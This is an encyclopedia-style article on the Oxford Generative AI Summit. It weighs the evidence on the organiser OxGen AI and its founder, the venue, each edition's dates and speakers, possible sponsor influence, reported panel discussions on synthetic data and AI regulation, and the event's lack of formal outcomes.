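# The Oxford Generative AI Summit

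## Who runs the summit and when it has met

A company called OxGen AI runs the Oxford Generative AI Summit, a yearly conference at Jesus College, Oxford, that first met in October 2023. Executives, officials, academics and journalists meet there to discuss how organisations use generative AI and how it affects society. Generative AI means AI systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request.

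The Oxford Generative AI Summit is a private conference with speakers and an audience. OxGen AI describes it as "multi-stakeholder", meaning that it brings together business, government, academia and other groups, none of which formally represents the others. Ministers and executives who speak there do not commit their governments or bargain for their industries. Some other summits on AI governance (the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI) are meetings of government delegations. The British government held one, the AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, weeks after the first Oxford meeting.

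### OxGen AI and its founder

Most public information about OxGen AI comes from the biographical notes of Cassidy Bereskin, its founder and director. The word "company" goes back to the author note for Bereskin (2023), in *Parliamentary Handbook on Disinformation, AI and Synthetic Media*, which describes OxGen AI as "a company that hosts" the summit. Authors usually supply such notes themselves, so this is probably her own description. An older version of *Cassidy Bereskin*, her profile page at the Oxford Internet Institute, the University department where she studies, used the vaguer "an organisation".

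Neither wording establishes whether OxGen AI aims to make a profit or who owns it. No registration number, accounts or list of directors has been found. "Company" is the best available word, but the only source for it is one line in a handbook on another subject.

According to the current version of the Oxford Internet Institute's *Cassidy Bereskin*, Bereskin took a master's degree there in 2021–22 and began a doctorate in October 2022, about a year before the summit first met. She studies whether content disclosure (telling viewers that AI made or altered an image, for instance with a label on it) works as a remedy for disinformation. Before the doctorate, she did research with the online safety team of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and worked on a large Canadian opinion survey about the COVID-19 pandemic. Her first degree was in political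 science, from McMaster University in Canada.

Bereskin, the founder, is a social scientist who studies online media and has a research interest in one fairly specific question of AI governance. The summit covers much more than that, and at least half of it is about business use of AI. In its press release for the 2025 summit, OxGen AI (2025) quoted Bereskin as founder and named nobody else from the organisation. It is not known how many people work for OxGen AI or whether anyone outside it has a say in the programme.

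### The host, the college and the University

The evidence suggests that the University of Oxford is connected to the Oxford Generative AI Summit but does not organise it, despite the event's name and its address at "Jesus College, University of Oxford".

OxGen AI hosts the summit, and named itself as the sole host in its 2025 release. ITIF's *Oxford Generative AI Summit 2024* (2024), an event notice from a visiting technology policy think tank based in Washington, also lists OxGen AI as the host and mentions the University only as a location. The summit's website and its address for press enquiries are outside the University's domain.

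The summit meets at Jesus College, in the Cheng Kar Shun Digital Hub, which is inside the Cheng Yu Tung Building according to The Oxford Magazine (2025), a local publication. Oxford's colleges belong to the University but govern themselves and run their own buildings. Many other events use the Digital Hub. In November 2023 the University invited the public to a panel there on whether people overrate the existential threat of AI (*Is the existential threat of AI overhyped?*, 2023, from TORCH, the University's humanities research centre). In May 2026 the space hosted an evening for founders and investors, Jesus College Entrepreneur Network & Ox Tech Week's *AI Innovation and Entrepreneurship Forum*. The choice of venue is therefore little evidence of who is behind an event. The terms on which OxGen AI uses the room, including whether it pays, are not public.

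The summit's links to the University are through individuals. Bereskin is a doctoral student there, and Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist and the Principal of Jesus College, was on the list of speakers for 2025. OxGen AI introduced Shadbolt as a "leading AI researcher" and left out his college post, which is odd if the aim was to advertise the college's backing. His presence makes it likely that he knows the event and thinks well enough of it to speak, but it doesn't show that the college is a partner.

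The Oxford Internet Institute comes closest to claiming the summit. Malbas (2023) included it in *Highlighting our work on Generative AI*, a round-up for the institute's website, but credited a doctoral student, Bereskin, with leading the summit's "development and delivery". By contrast, he wrote that the institute itself "hosted" a visiting professor's talk on AI-powered fake news. He also mentioned two symposia on AI and journalism that another doctoral student, Felix Simon, held at Balliol College in the spring and summer of 2023. It seems to have been fairly normal that year for the institute's students to hold generative AI events in college rooms.

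No published text names the University, the institute or Jesus College as an organiser, partner or funder of the summit, though a private agreement could exist. On the present evidence, a statement made at the summit has no institutional backing from Oxford beyond the speaker's own authority.

### The editions so far

The summit's dates have to be pieced together from notices by the organiser, speakers' employers and event directories. The sources for 2025 are Talan's *Oxford Generative AI Summit* (2025), an advance notice from a consultancy whose head of data protection was due to speak, and a short item published after the event by Ditchley (2025), a British foundation that convenes policy discussions. The only source for 2026 is a directory entry, allai.events' *Oxford Generative AI Summit*.

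| Edition | Date | Place | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | October, no later than the 27th | Not stated | None | Malbas |
| 2024 | 17 October | Jesus College | None | ITIF |
| 2025 | 16–17 October | Digital Hub, Jesus College | "Over 200" and "over 250", both expected | OxGen AI; Talan |
| 2026 | 15–16 October, unconfirmed | Digital Hub, Jesus College | "250+", expected | allai.events |

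Malbas wrote on 27 October 2023 that the first summit had taken place that month, but the exact dates are missing. For 2024, ITIF gave a single date, a Thursday, which could be the whole event or just the day its own speaker appeared. The 2025 summit ran from Thursday to Friday, and the dates listed for 2026 fall on the same weekdays, so the 2024 summit may also have lasted two days, though nothing confirms this.

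In the 2025 release, Cristina Lawrence, an executive at the marketing agency Razorfish, told OxGen AI that her firm was taking part "for the third consecutive year", which is consistent with annual summits in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2025 summit took place in October. Ditchley reported the following month that its director, James Arroyo, had held an on-stage conversation there, and linked to a recording.

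Nobody has published a headcount for any year. Both figures for 2025 were published before the event, so neither is a count. OxGen AI announced "over 200 in-person attendees" six days ahead, and Talan put the number at more than 250. The 2026 listing gives 250, but the difference between that and OxGen AI's 2025 figure doesn't show that the summit is growing. The figures suggest an event for a few hundred people at most. OxGen AI also promised more than 50 speakers for 2025. If the 200 included them, about one attendee in four was a speaker.

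It is unclear whether the 2026 summit took place. The allai.events entry, which was online in July 2026, gives plausible dates in mid-October, when the summit met in earlier years. But it also lists the event as starting and ending at midnight, which suggests that no one had checked the page closely. As of early December 2026, no account by an attendee, speaker or news outlet has turned up to confirm that the summit went ahead.

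The lack of reports is weak evidence that the 2026 summit did not take place. Ditchley's note on the 2025 edition appeared within four weeks of it, and more than seven weeks have now passed since the listed dates for 2026. But few records exist of any edition, and the 2024 one would look almost as doubtful if ITIF had not sent a speaker. Until someone who was there reports on it, the 2026 summit is best treated as announced but unconfirmed.

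### Admission, tickets and sponsors

OxGen AI sells or allocates places through its own website, and no ticket price for any edition has appeared elsewhere. The allai.events page has a ticket button but refers readers to OxGen AI's site for the price.

The rules of admission are just as unclear. The 2026 listing in allai.events advertises 250 "carefully selected" attendees, which suggests that someone vets applications, but it gives no criteria, and event directories often copy such phrases from promotional text. OxGen AI wrote that it designed the 2025 summit for "leaders across business, government, academia, and the media", and directed readers to the website to register. That seems more like open registration for a target audience. Both could be true if anyone may apply and OxGen AI chooses among the applicants.

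An advertisement from the German chemicals company BASF offers slight evidence that the 2025 summit was not only for leaders. *Oxford Generative AI Summit 2025*, on BASF's careers pages, invites readers to meet the company at the event and lists a member of staff for "Talent Attraction & Employer Branding" as the contact. Firms do not usually send recruiters to meet ministers and chief executives, so BASF presumably also expected students or early-career researchers, which would be unsurprising in Oxford during term.

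No list of sponsors is available for any year. The closest thing to one is the group of companies OxGen AI quoted in the 2025 release: Razorfish, the chip designer XMOS and the software group Adaptavist. All three quotes were mildly promotional. The chief executive of XMOS, for example, said hardware design is the next frontier for generative AI. Conference organisers often give sponsors this kind of space, and Razorfish's three years of attendance look like a standing commercial relationship. However, OxGen AI did not call any of the three a sponsor, and neither Talan nor BASF described itself as one.

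The missing information about funding matters more than the missing ticket price. Ticket buyers and companies with products to sell probably fund the conference, which has a few hundred attendees and more than 50 speakers. If companies pay, they may also influence who speaks. No public information shows whether this happens at the summit.

Descriptions of the summit are not much help either, because they tend to share a single origin. ITIF in 2024 and BASF in 2025 described it in nearly the same sentence, including the promise to "dive deep into the use cases". The two organisations are unrelated, so they almost certainly took the wording from OxGen AI. Their notices are good evidence that they took part, or planned to, but poor evidence of what the summit is like.

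### The Synthetic Media Forum and similar names

The Oxford Synthetic Media Forum, an earlier conference of the same kind, met in the city in early 2023. The Flickr Foundation, which had a panellist there, called it "Oxford's first conference on generative AI" in its note *Oxford Synthetic Media Forum 2023* (2023). Malbas wrote that students of the Oxford Internet Institute were "at the forefront" of the forum, and he mentioned Bereskin's summit in the same sentence. The two events came from the same circle of students, but neither Malbas nor the Flickr Foundation named the forum's organisers or connected Bereskin with it, so calling it the summit's forerunner would be a guess.

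Two other events have similar names and could be confused with this one. The Oxford Artificial Intelligence Summit is a short course from the University's continuing-education department. Oxford Lifelong Learning's *The Oxford Artificial Intelligence Summit 2025* describes a course on AI agents, and its *The Oxford AI Summit 2026* describes one on building software with AI, for a fee of £650. The Generative AI Summit in London is a commercial conference for companies adopting the technology. Its 2026 edition is scheduled for April at a hotel in west London, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *4'th annual GENERATIVE AI SUMMIT* (2026).

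## Who speaks and what the programme covers

### The format and the 2025 agenda

The 2025 summit offered keynotes, panels and fireside chats (informal interviews on stage) over two days, according to OxGen AI's press release. No full programme for any edition has turned up, but a few sessions are documented. Talan advertised an hour-long panel for the Friday afternoon, "Generative AI, Privacy, and Data Protection". Ditchley's director had a fireside chat that Ditchley listed as "AI: From Sci Fi to Reality". *Why Human Data Still Matters in the Age of AI*, an article published by the marketing agency Razorfish the week after the summit, describes a panel on synthetic data, which is generated by a model instead of collected from people or events. That panel had three speakers, a moderator and questions from the audience.

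These three sessions are probably a small part of the programme. OxGen AI promised 50 or more speakers, enough to fill at least a dozen sessions of four people each, and more if some gave keynotes alone.

OxGen AI divided the 2025 agenda into two parts, the first on adopting generative and agentic AI. Agentic AI systems carry out tasks of several steps with little human direction. Asked about a business trip, a chatbot might write an itinerary, while an agentic system might also book the train and file the expense claim. For this part, OxGen AI asked how leaders can "unlock value from, and stay ahead of" developments in AI. The question presupposes that organisations will adopt the technology.

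The second part, "Generative AI & Society", covered how AI affects the way people work, learn, and create and consume online information. OxGen AI described it in terms of social change and did not say what governments should do, although it sounds closer to AI governance than the first part does. The release does not contain the words "risk" or "regulation". The closest it comes is a remark about "safe, reliable, and beneficial AI" from Neal Riley of the software company The Adaptavist Group.

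Individual sessions did cover regulation. A panel on privacy and data protection almost certainly discussed it, since data protection is a body of law. It is unknown how many other sessions dealt with legal questions.

### Whether the emphasis has moved

OxGen AI's own description of the 2023 summit is missing, so any account of a shift since then is incomplete. The first summit took place when AI safety was prominent in British politics. *Sir Nigel Shadbolt at the AI Fringe* (2023), a round-up from the Open Data Institute (ODI), listed it with the government's AI Safety Summit and the AI Fringe, a series of public discussions held in parallel with the government's summit. But the ODI grouped these events because they happened within a few weeks of each other, and did not describe the discussions in Oxford.

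The only description of the 2024 programme is one sentence in ITIF's notice. It lists use cases, "societal implications" and the future of generative AI, in that order, and gives the subject of ITIF's own speaker as "balancing bold innovation with responsible practices". Business use was therefore already part of the description, and listed first, a year before the two-part agenda.

The clearest addition in 2025 was agentic AI, at a time when companies were starting to sell AI agents in earnest. The 2026 listing on allai.events focuses more on business. It puts "enterprise leaders" first among the participants and describes the summit as an event for senior people deciding how their organisations should adopt AI, and as a place where startup founders could meet partners and investors. But it also includes "regulatory frameworks" among the subjects of past editions, which neither the 2024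 notice nor the 2025 release listed.

The summit may have drifted towards business use, but the evidence is poor. It consists of one sentence from a speaker's employer, a press release and a directory entry, and a longer text aimed at ticket buyers will naturally include more about business. None of these sources supports the stronger idea that the summit began as a meeting about risk and became a trade event.

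### Speakers in 2023 and 2024

Sir Nigel Shadbolt is the only person known to have given a keynote in 2023. The evidence is a listing in clip.africa's video directory, titled *keynote address from sir nigel shadbolt*, for a recording of just over half an hour. By then he was Principal of Jesus College and had co-founded the Open Data Institute (ODI).

Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, is the only speaker clearly linked to 2024. ITIF now describes her as its former head of digital policy for the UK and EU, presumably the post she held at the time. Its notice is in the present tense ("speaks about"), which suggests she was due to speak but does not confirm that she did.

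The 2026 listing on allai.events also lists the American technology official Michael Kratsios, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, and Nigel Toon, chief executive of the British chip designer Graphcore, as past speakers. It gives no years, and no better source has been found for any of the three.

The listing also wrongly describes Kratsios as a former science and technology adviser to the US president. He was director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in May 2026, when he gave the interview in the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026). The error may come from confusing this post with his earlier one as Chief Technology Officer of the United States.

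If Kratsios did speak at the summit, 2023 or 2024 seems more likely than 2025. By October 2025 he was back in the White House, and OxGen AI is unlikely to have left a serving presidential adviser out of its press release. In June 2023 he was a managing director at Scale AI, an American company that supplies data for training AI models, according to *Geopolitics of AI and Digital Innovation*, an Oxford Internet Institute notice for a separate talk at Oxford's business school. That talk was four months before the first summit, and someone compiling a list of past speakers could have confused the two events. If he did speak at the summit in 2023 or 2024, he did so as a technology executive and former official, not as a representative of the US government.

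### Speakers in 2025, announced and confirmed

OxGen AI named 13 speakers for 2025 in its advance release of 10 October. The Oxford Magazine printed the same names, also in advance. The table lists the speakers by main affiliation and gives their posts.

| Announced speaker | Post | Main affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Co-founder, Entrepreneurs First (startup investor) | Business |
| James Manyika | Senior vice president, Google and Alphabet | Business |
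| Peter Hill | Chief technology officer, Synthesia (AI video) | Business |
| Euan Blair | Founder and chief executive, Multiverse (workplace training) | Business |
| Prashanth Chandrasekar | Chief executive, Stack Overflow (programmers' forum) | Business |
| Daniel Hulme | Chief AI officer, WPP (advertising); also runs Satalia and Conscium | Business |
| Gina Neff | Executive director, Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy | University |
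| Nigel Shadbolt | Principal, Jesus College, Oxford | University |
| Philip Torr | Professor of engineering science, Oxford | University |
| Lionel Tarassenko | Professor of electrical engineering, Oxford; member of the House of Lords | University |
| Kanishka Narayan | Junior minister, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Government |
| Kenneth Cukier | Deputy executive editor, *The Economist* | Media |
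| Nighat Dad | Member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions | Oversight body |

Of the 13 people listed, six come from business, four from universities, and one each from government, the media and the Oversight Board. Three of the four academics work in Oxford.

Two of these people could go in another row. Tarassenko is a peer, and so takes part in making law, but he is also President of Reuben College, Oxford. He put his academic posts on the title slide of *Generative AI*, a talk he gave in London (Tarassenko, 2026). Clifford has moved between business and government. In 2023 he was the Prime Minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit, and London Tech Week, a large technology conference, later billed him as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities. OxGen AI mentioned only his company, so he may have given up the advisory role by October 2025. Moving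 both men to government would still leave business as the largest group, with five names, compared with three from universities and three from government or Parliament.

The count is weak evidence about the summit as a whole, because OxGen AI chose these 13 from more than 50 speakers. Organisers feature the people most likely to impress readers in a press release, so they will pick a serving minister or a Google executive over a little-known consultant.

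No account from after the event confirms that any of the 13 spoke. The 2026 listing on allai.events includes Manyika, Clifford and Shadbolt among past speakers, but its author may have copied an advance list. The same paragraph leaves out Narayan, which is a little surprising, since organisers like to mention ministers. He may have cancelled, or the author may have preferred more famous names.

Six other people spoke in 2025, according to their own organisations or those of fellow speakers. Razorfish reported that its executive Cristina Lawrence shared the synthetic data panel with Graham Gannon, a director of engineering at Google, and Jason Mander, chief insight officer at the survey company GWI. Beatrice Nolan, technology editor at *Fortune*, moderated. The other two were James Arroyo, director of Ditchley, and William Tunstall-Pedoe, founder and chief executive of Unlikely AI, who held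 the fireside chat. Talan announced that its head of data protection, Camilla Winlo, would speak on a panel, but no later report of her panel has appeared.

Adding these seven to the 13 gives 20 names for 2025, 11 of them from business. This larger sample is also skewed, because companies publicise their speakers more than universities or ministries do. At least 30 speakers remain unidentified.

The well-known speakers are also regulars at British AI events. The ODI reported that Shadbolt, Neff and Clifford had all spoken at the AI Fringe in 2023. Their inclusion on the Oxford list shows that OxGen AI can attract established speakers, or at least get their agreement to be announced. It is not a special endorsement of OxGen AI, because they accept many such invitations.

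### What sponsors and other companies do there

Companies send speakers to the summit, supply quotes for its publicity and use the event to recruit. It is unclear which of them also pay.

Razorfish did the most in 2025. Lawrence praised the summit in the press release and said the agency was "leading important conversations" there. She then sat on a panel. Razorfish later published an article about the discussion on its website, including a section on "The Razorfish Approach" to combining AI tools with data from real people. In the article, Razorfish put the number of participants at over 250, the same figure Talan had given in advance.

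In the press release, Mark Lippett, chief executive of the chip designer XMOS, used the phrase "generative system design". XMOS also uses the phrase to promote a type of chip whose behaviour customers can describe in ordinary language, so his comment was in effect an advertisement. XMOS's *GenSoC* presents the chip as a new product category, and one of the company's product announcements includes the phrase "the modern era of generative system design". It is unknown whether Lippett or anyone else from XMOS spoke at the summit.

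Riley's quote, given on behalf of The Adaptavist Group and its subsidiary Salable, was less specific. He said people from different backgrounds, sectors and disciplines need to coordinate to make the most of AI. BASF listed the summit as a recruiting event and mentioned no speaker of its own.

### The case for mixing sectors

Riley's remark is close to the organiser's case for the event. OxGen AI wanted "cross-sector participation and dialogue" among people dealing with the same technology, and Bereskin called the summit a forum where leaders share how they use AI and how it is changing life and work. The idea is reasonable because officials who write rules for AI often have little direct knowledge of how companies use it, and companies may not hear about harms until someone complains. A small meeting between the two groups should help with both problems.

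The mix of speakers varied between sessions. All the panellists in the synthetic data session worked for companies, and the only outsider was the journalist who chaired it. The fireside chat was more mixed, with the head of a policy foundation and the founder of an AI company.

OxGen AI also left civil society, such as charities, campaign groups and unions, out of its intended audience. The ODI included civil society when describing the audience for its own summit in November 2023, where Linda Bonyo, founder of the Kenyan organisation Lawyers Hub, argued that discussions of technology too often exclude such groups. Of the 13 people named in the Oxford release, Nighat Dad comes closest to representing civil society, since she is a digital rights campaigner as well as a member of the Oversight Board.

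The main reason for caution is that many of the companies involved sell AI or related services. Google and Synthesia sell AI products, Talan sells advice on data privacy, and Razorfish sells marketing that uses AI. Their staff may well know the subject better than anyone else available, which is a good reason to invite them, but they also have an interest in which questions come up. A programme that relies on them will tend to have more sessions on how to adopt AI well than on whether to adopt it, even if no speaker misleads the audience.

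Sponsorship does not have to narrow an event. The ODI had sponsors too, and said their support allowed it to admit anyone free of charge. With the Oxford summit, though, outsiders cannot tell what sponsors get in return.

The synthetic data panel discussed whether companies should replace data from real people with data from models. Two of the three panellists came from GWI and Razorfish, firms with a business relationship and a stake in the same answer. GWI sells survey data from real people, and Razorfish described GWI as a partner whose data it uses in its work for clients. The audience may have heard about this on the day. No source shows that Razorfish, GWI or any other company paid for a place on stage.

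## What was said and what came of it

### The 2025 panel on synthetic data

The fullest written account of any session at the summit is Razorfish's article about the 2025 synthetic data panel. Razorfish executive Cristina Lawrence sat on the panel, so the article is one participant's account, and no transcript has turned up to check it against.

The panel discussed whether "the industry" should turn to synthetic data now that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are using up existing data so fast. The question mixes two uses of synthetic data. AI developers train models on text that other models wrote, partly because the supply of human writing is limited. Market researchers use answers generated by a model in place of survey responses. They describe a person to the model, such as a 35-year-old nurse in Leeds, ask it the survey question, and repeat this with other descriptions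 until they have a sample. Most of the remarks Razorfish reported were about market research, although a shortage of training text has little to do with surveys.

Jason Mander of the survey company GWI argued that people are "complex and messy" and buy things that contradict what they say they care about. He feared that synthetic data would lose this complexity. GWI had been testing such data and found the results "nowhere near passable yet", though they might one day be "good enough". Razorfish did not explain what GWI had tested or what it would have considered passable. The finding suited GWI's business and concerned the models of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

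Mander's argument is weaker than it looks, because ordinary surveys have the same problem. If people say one thing and buy another, asking them won't reveal it. Razorfish's own example was political polling, where traditional methods often fail to capture how people will vote even though the data comes from humans. A better argument, later in the article, is that people sometimes answer research questions insincerely and synthetic data can amplify the error. But the remedy for that would be records of what people do, such as purchases, not just more interviews.

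Graham Gannon of Google said that the company uses synthetic data selectively, to fill gaps, and under tight controls. He said it can improve accuracy but is "nowhere near as good" as collecting real data in the field. He also warned that relying on it too heavily creates a "hall of mirrors effect", presumably meaning that models trained on other models' output stop reflecting the real world. Gannon's caution counts for more than Mander's, since Google sells AI and has no obvious reason to play synthetic data down. Razorfish did not report which Google products or teams he was talking about.

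Razorfish also cited a GWI finding that 84% of advertising and marketing professionals already use AI tools at work. When GWI asked what stood in the way of adoption, the most common answer was "none", particularly among younger professionals. The panel concluded that cultural and generational resistance would soon disappear. If the answers came from the same marketing professionals, that conclusion seems premature, because their lack of objections is weak evidence about teachers or civil servants. Razorfish gave no sample size, country or date for the survey, and "use" could mean anything from daily work to an occasional question.

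According to Razorfish, the panel agreed on five principles for companies:

1. Use synthetic data to fill gaps, not as a foundation.
2. Rely on human experts, both to use AI tools and to interpret the output.
3. Base conclusions on data from real people.
4. Put legal compliance and security first, especially with data the company has collected itself.
5. Train staff to understand AI.

Lawrence's practical reason for the last one was that an inexperienced person may take a tool's output at face value and miss its mistakes. The principles are sensible but vague, and a company could not use them to decide how much synthetic data is too much.

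### The 2024 panel on regulation

The only detailed account of the 2024 summit comes from Larry Magid, an American technology journalist who runs the online-safety non-profit ConnectSafely. In *Oxford University Panel Discusses AI Regulation*, Magid (2025) described a panel he sat on with Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research institute), Rafaela Nicolazzi of OpenAI, and Joslyn Barnhart, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute moderated. The article adds five names to the 2024 programme and confirms that the summit took place, which ITIF's notice did not quite do. It also shows that AI governance was a real part of the programme.

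Magid reported "nearly unanimous consensus" among his panel and other speakers that AI regulation is inevitable and necessary. Most people also seemed to agree with him that governments should aim rules at real harms, keep them flexible and avoid micromanaging the technology.

This agreement, as Magid reported it, is no evidence of what rules OpenAI or Google DeepMind would accept. A company can support regulation in general and still oppose almost any particular rule, and Magid named no bill, licence or safety test that the panel supported. He also didn't attribute any remark to Anderljung, Nicolazzi or Barnhart individually.

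A couple of speakers worried that countries and American states were passing conflicting AI laws. Linda Lurie, who had worked in the Biden White House's science and technology office and had since joined the consultancy WestExec Advisors, predicted in an interview with Magid at the summit that companies would have to follow the strictest rules among the places where they operate. She called this "kind of unfair and undemocratic", presumably because a company with one product worldwide will often build it to the strictest standard, so that one legislature in effect decides for people who never elected it.

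Lurie wanted governments to start by identifying gaps in their existing laws, then fill them consistently across countries, with advice from companies and civil society. This could leave gaps open for years while countries try to agree, but Magid did not report whether anyone at the summit raised that objection.

Several people worried that a few large companies, mostly American, would dominate generative AI and shut out poorer regions, especially in Africa and Latin America. Magid added that models trained on internet data, most of which comes from wealthier countries, can have built-in biases. An unnamed British politician told him she hoped regulation would prevent the kind of dominance large companies have in social media and search. Magid hoped so too but was "not convinced".

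Magid listed misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people) among the attendees' worries, but he reported no discussion of them. No account of a session on disinformation has turned up for any year, which is surprising because the founder researches the subject. Magid also did not mention catastrophic risk from advanced AI, a subject Anderljung's institute studies, though this omission may reflect his interests more than what was discussed.

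Michael Kratsios most likely appeared at the 2024 summit. allai.events listed his appearance without a date, but Magid wrote in the article that people at the 2024 summit ranged from "Donald Trump's former CTO" to Labour MPs, and the first description fits Kratsios.

### Sessions with little or no written record

Written accounts of the other known sessions give only a title or a one-line description. Ditchley reported that the 2025 fireside chat between its director, James Arroyo, and William Tunstall-Pedoe of Unlikely AI "explored issues round ethical product design". Its note does not include either man's views, but it links to a recording of the full conversation.

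Talan's notice for the 2025 privacy panel and ITIF's notice for Ayesha Bhatti's 2024 session give only the subject. The site clip.africa listed a video of Sir Nigel Shadbolt's 2023 keynote, but the title does not give his topic.

The listings for Shadbolt and Arroyo show that someone filmed sessions in at least two years. OxGen AI may well have recordings of others.

### Statements, reports and commitments

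The summit has no known formal results. No declaration, set of recommendations or other statement adopted by the summit or its participants has turned up for any edition outside OxGen AI's own website, the natural place to post one. A statement that appeared only there, and that no speaker, sponsor or journalist repeated, would probably have had little influence.

Razorfish's five principles come closest, but they cover one panel rather than the whole summit, and only Razorfish is known to have published them. There is no sign that Google or GWI approved the wording.

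No published report of the proceedings has turned up either. In its release for 2025, OxGen AI promised "meaningful dialogue" and did not mention a report, a declaration or recommendations, so it would be unfair to fault the summit for not producing them. But OxGen AI also hoped that this dialogue would "help shape the future of generative AI and society", and readers can reasonably ask how it would do that.

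No company or government is known to have made a commitment as a result of the summit, either. The best opportunity for one was probably in 2025, when OxGen AI announced both a serving British technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, and a senior Google executive, James Manyika. No announcement by either man has been traced to the summit.

No known policy document cites the summit. This is the least certain of the negative findings, because an ordinary web search could miss a passing reference in a consultation response or a committee's written evidence.

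### The parliamentary handbook

Cassidy Bereskin, the summit's founder, wrote the *Parliamentary Handbook on Disinformation, AI and Synthetic Media*. The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA), a network of about 180 parliaments and legislatures, published it in December 2023, less than two months after the first summit. The CPA worked with the Organization of American States (OAS), a body of governments in the Americas. If this handbook for legislators drew on the summit, it would be a real, if modest, policy result.

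Bereskin was mainly concerned with "synthetic disinformation", meaning disinformation that people make or improve with AI. She argued that it is cheaper, more realistic and easier to tailor to an audience than earlier kinds. One of her examples was a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, berating his staff, which quickly gathered 1.5 million hits in October 2023. She also warned of the "liar's dividend", where a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that fakes are common.

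Her recommendations to parliaments included clear labels on AI-generated content, public education, research into which remedies work, and coordination with AI companies and social media platforms. She was particularly interested in Content Credentials, a technical standard for attaching information about a file's origin and history to the file. She thought such labels should give readers context, like a nutrition label on food, without judging whether the content is true, because such judgments could threaten free expression.

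The evidence suggests that the handbook is separate from the summit, though several of these ideas would have fitted the summit well. The summit appears only in the note about the author, and none of the 77 footnotes cites it. Bereskin could have cited it, since she discussed an American executive order issued on 30 October 2023, after the summit ended. The credits list her as a technical consultant under the OAS, with no mention of OxGen AI in that role.

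The launch had no visible connection with Oxford either. The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association launched the handbook at its own three-day online conference, according to its announcement, *Parliamentarians discuss AI and disinformation challenges at CPA conference*, which does not mention the summit. Bereskin's profile at the Oxford Internet Institute lists the two projects separately.

Her doctoral research on labelling is enough to explain the handbook's contents. Someone at the summit may have given her an idea or introduced her to an official, but nothing published suggests this. The handbook is evidence that the summit's founder has advised legislators, but counting it as a product of the summit would be a mistake.

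### Bletchley Park and the Reuters Institute

The British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 drew about 150 representatives, fewer people than OxGen AI expected in 2025, but it ended with a declaration by 28 countries and the launch of an AI Safety Institute, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*. It also led to a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The ministers at Bletchley were acting for their governments, unlike the speakers in Oxford.

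The Bletchley Declaration gave critics a definite, signed text to judge. McBride, who moderated the Oxford regulation panel a year later, told the University of Oxford that the declaration was "unlikely to amount to much". John Tasioulas, who directs the University's Institute for Ethics in AI, thought its value might be largely symbolic.

A closer comparison is the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), the written record of a conference that the University's journalism research centre held on 17 March 2026. The conference did not produce a declaration either, but the institute published panel summaries, videos and a reading list. The record shows that McBride, who also spoke there, warned policymakers about the consequences of falling behind in AI, and that the economist Max Kasy disputed the idea that AI is improving exponentially. The institute also corrected a quote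 that it had attributed to the wrong speaker. A similar record would let readers judge the Oxford summit by its discussions rather than its speaker list.

### Influence that leaves no document

A forum can matter without producing any text, for example if two people meet there and later work together. Nathan Davies, an Oxford doctoral student who moderated panels in 2024, told Magid that "it's rare" to find policymakers, academics and businesspeople in one place. *The UK AI Safety Summit* (Tasioulas, Thomaz and colleagues, 2023), a collection of comments by Oxford academics, mentions a similar argument about the Bletchley Park summit, that bringing everyone together can count as a success in itself.

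The argument is reasonable but harder to apply to Oxford. Several of the academics thought China's presence at Bletchley Park was a major achievement, because no effective global rules are possible without it. Nobody has identified a comparable group that the Oxford summit brought together for the first time. Many of its best-known speakers already meet at other British AI events, so some of the conversations would probably have happened anyway.

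Magid's article is the best evidence for this kind of influence. At the summit he questioned a politician about the power of large companies and interviewed a former White House official, then published their answers. This is a small example of the exchange between sectors that the organiser promises, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a policy or an opinion.

Stronger evidence could include an official saying publicly that a discussion in Oxford had led a department to change a draft rule, or research partners saying they had first met there. Organisers could also ask attendees six months later what they had done differently and publish the answers, including those from people who had done nothing. Some evidence about ministers may already be public, because British government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. If Narayan's department had no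 contact with a company before October 2025 and met it soon afterwards, the summit might be the reason, but this would need to be checked.
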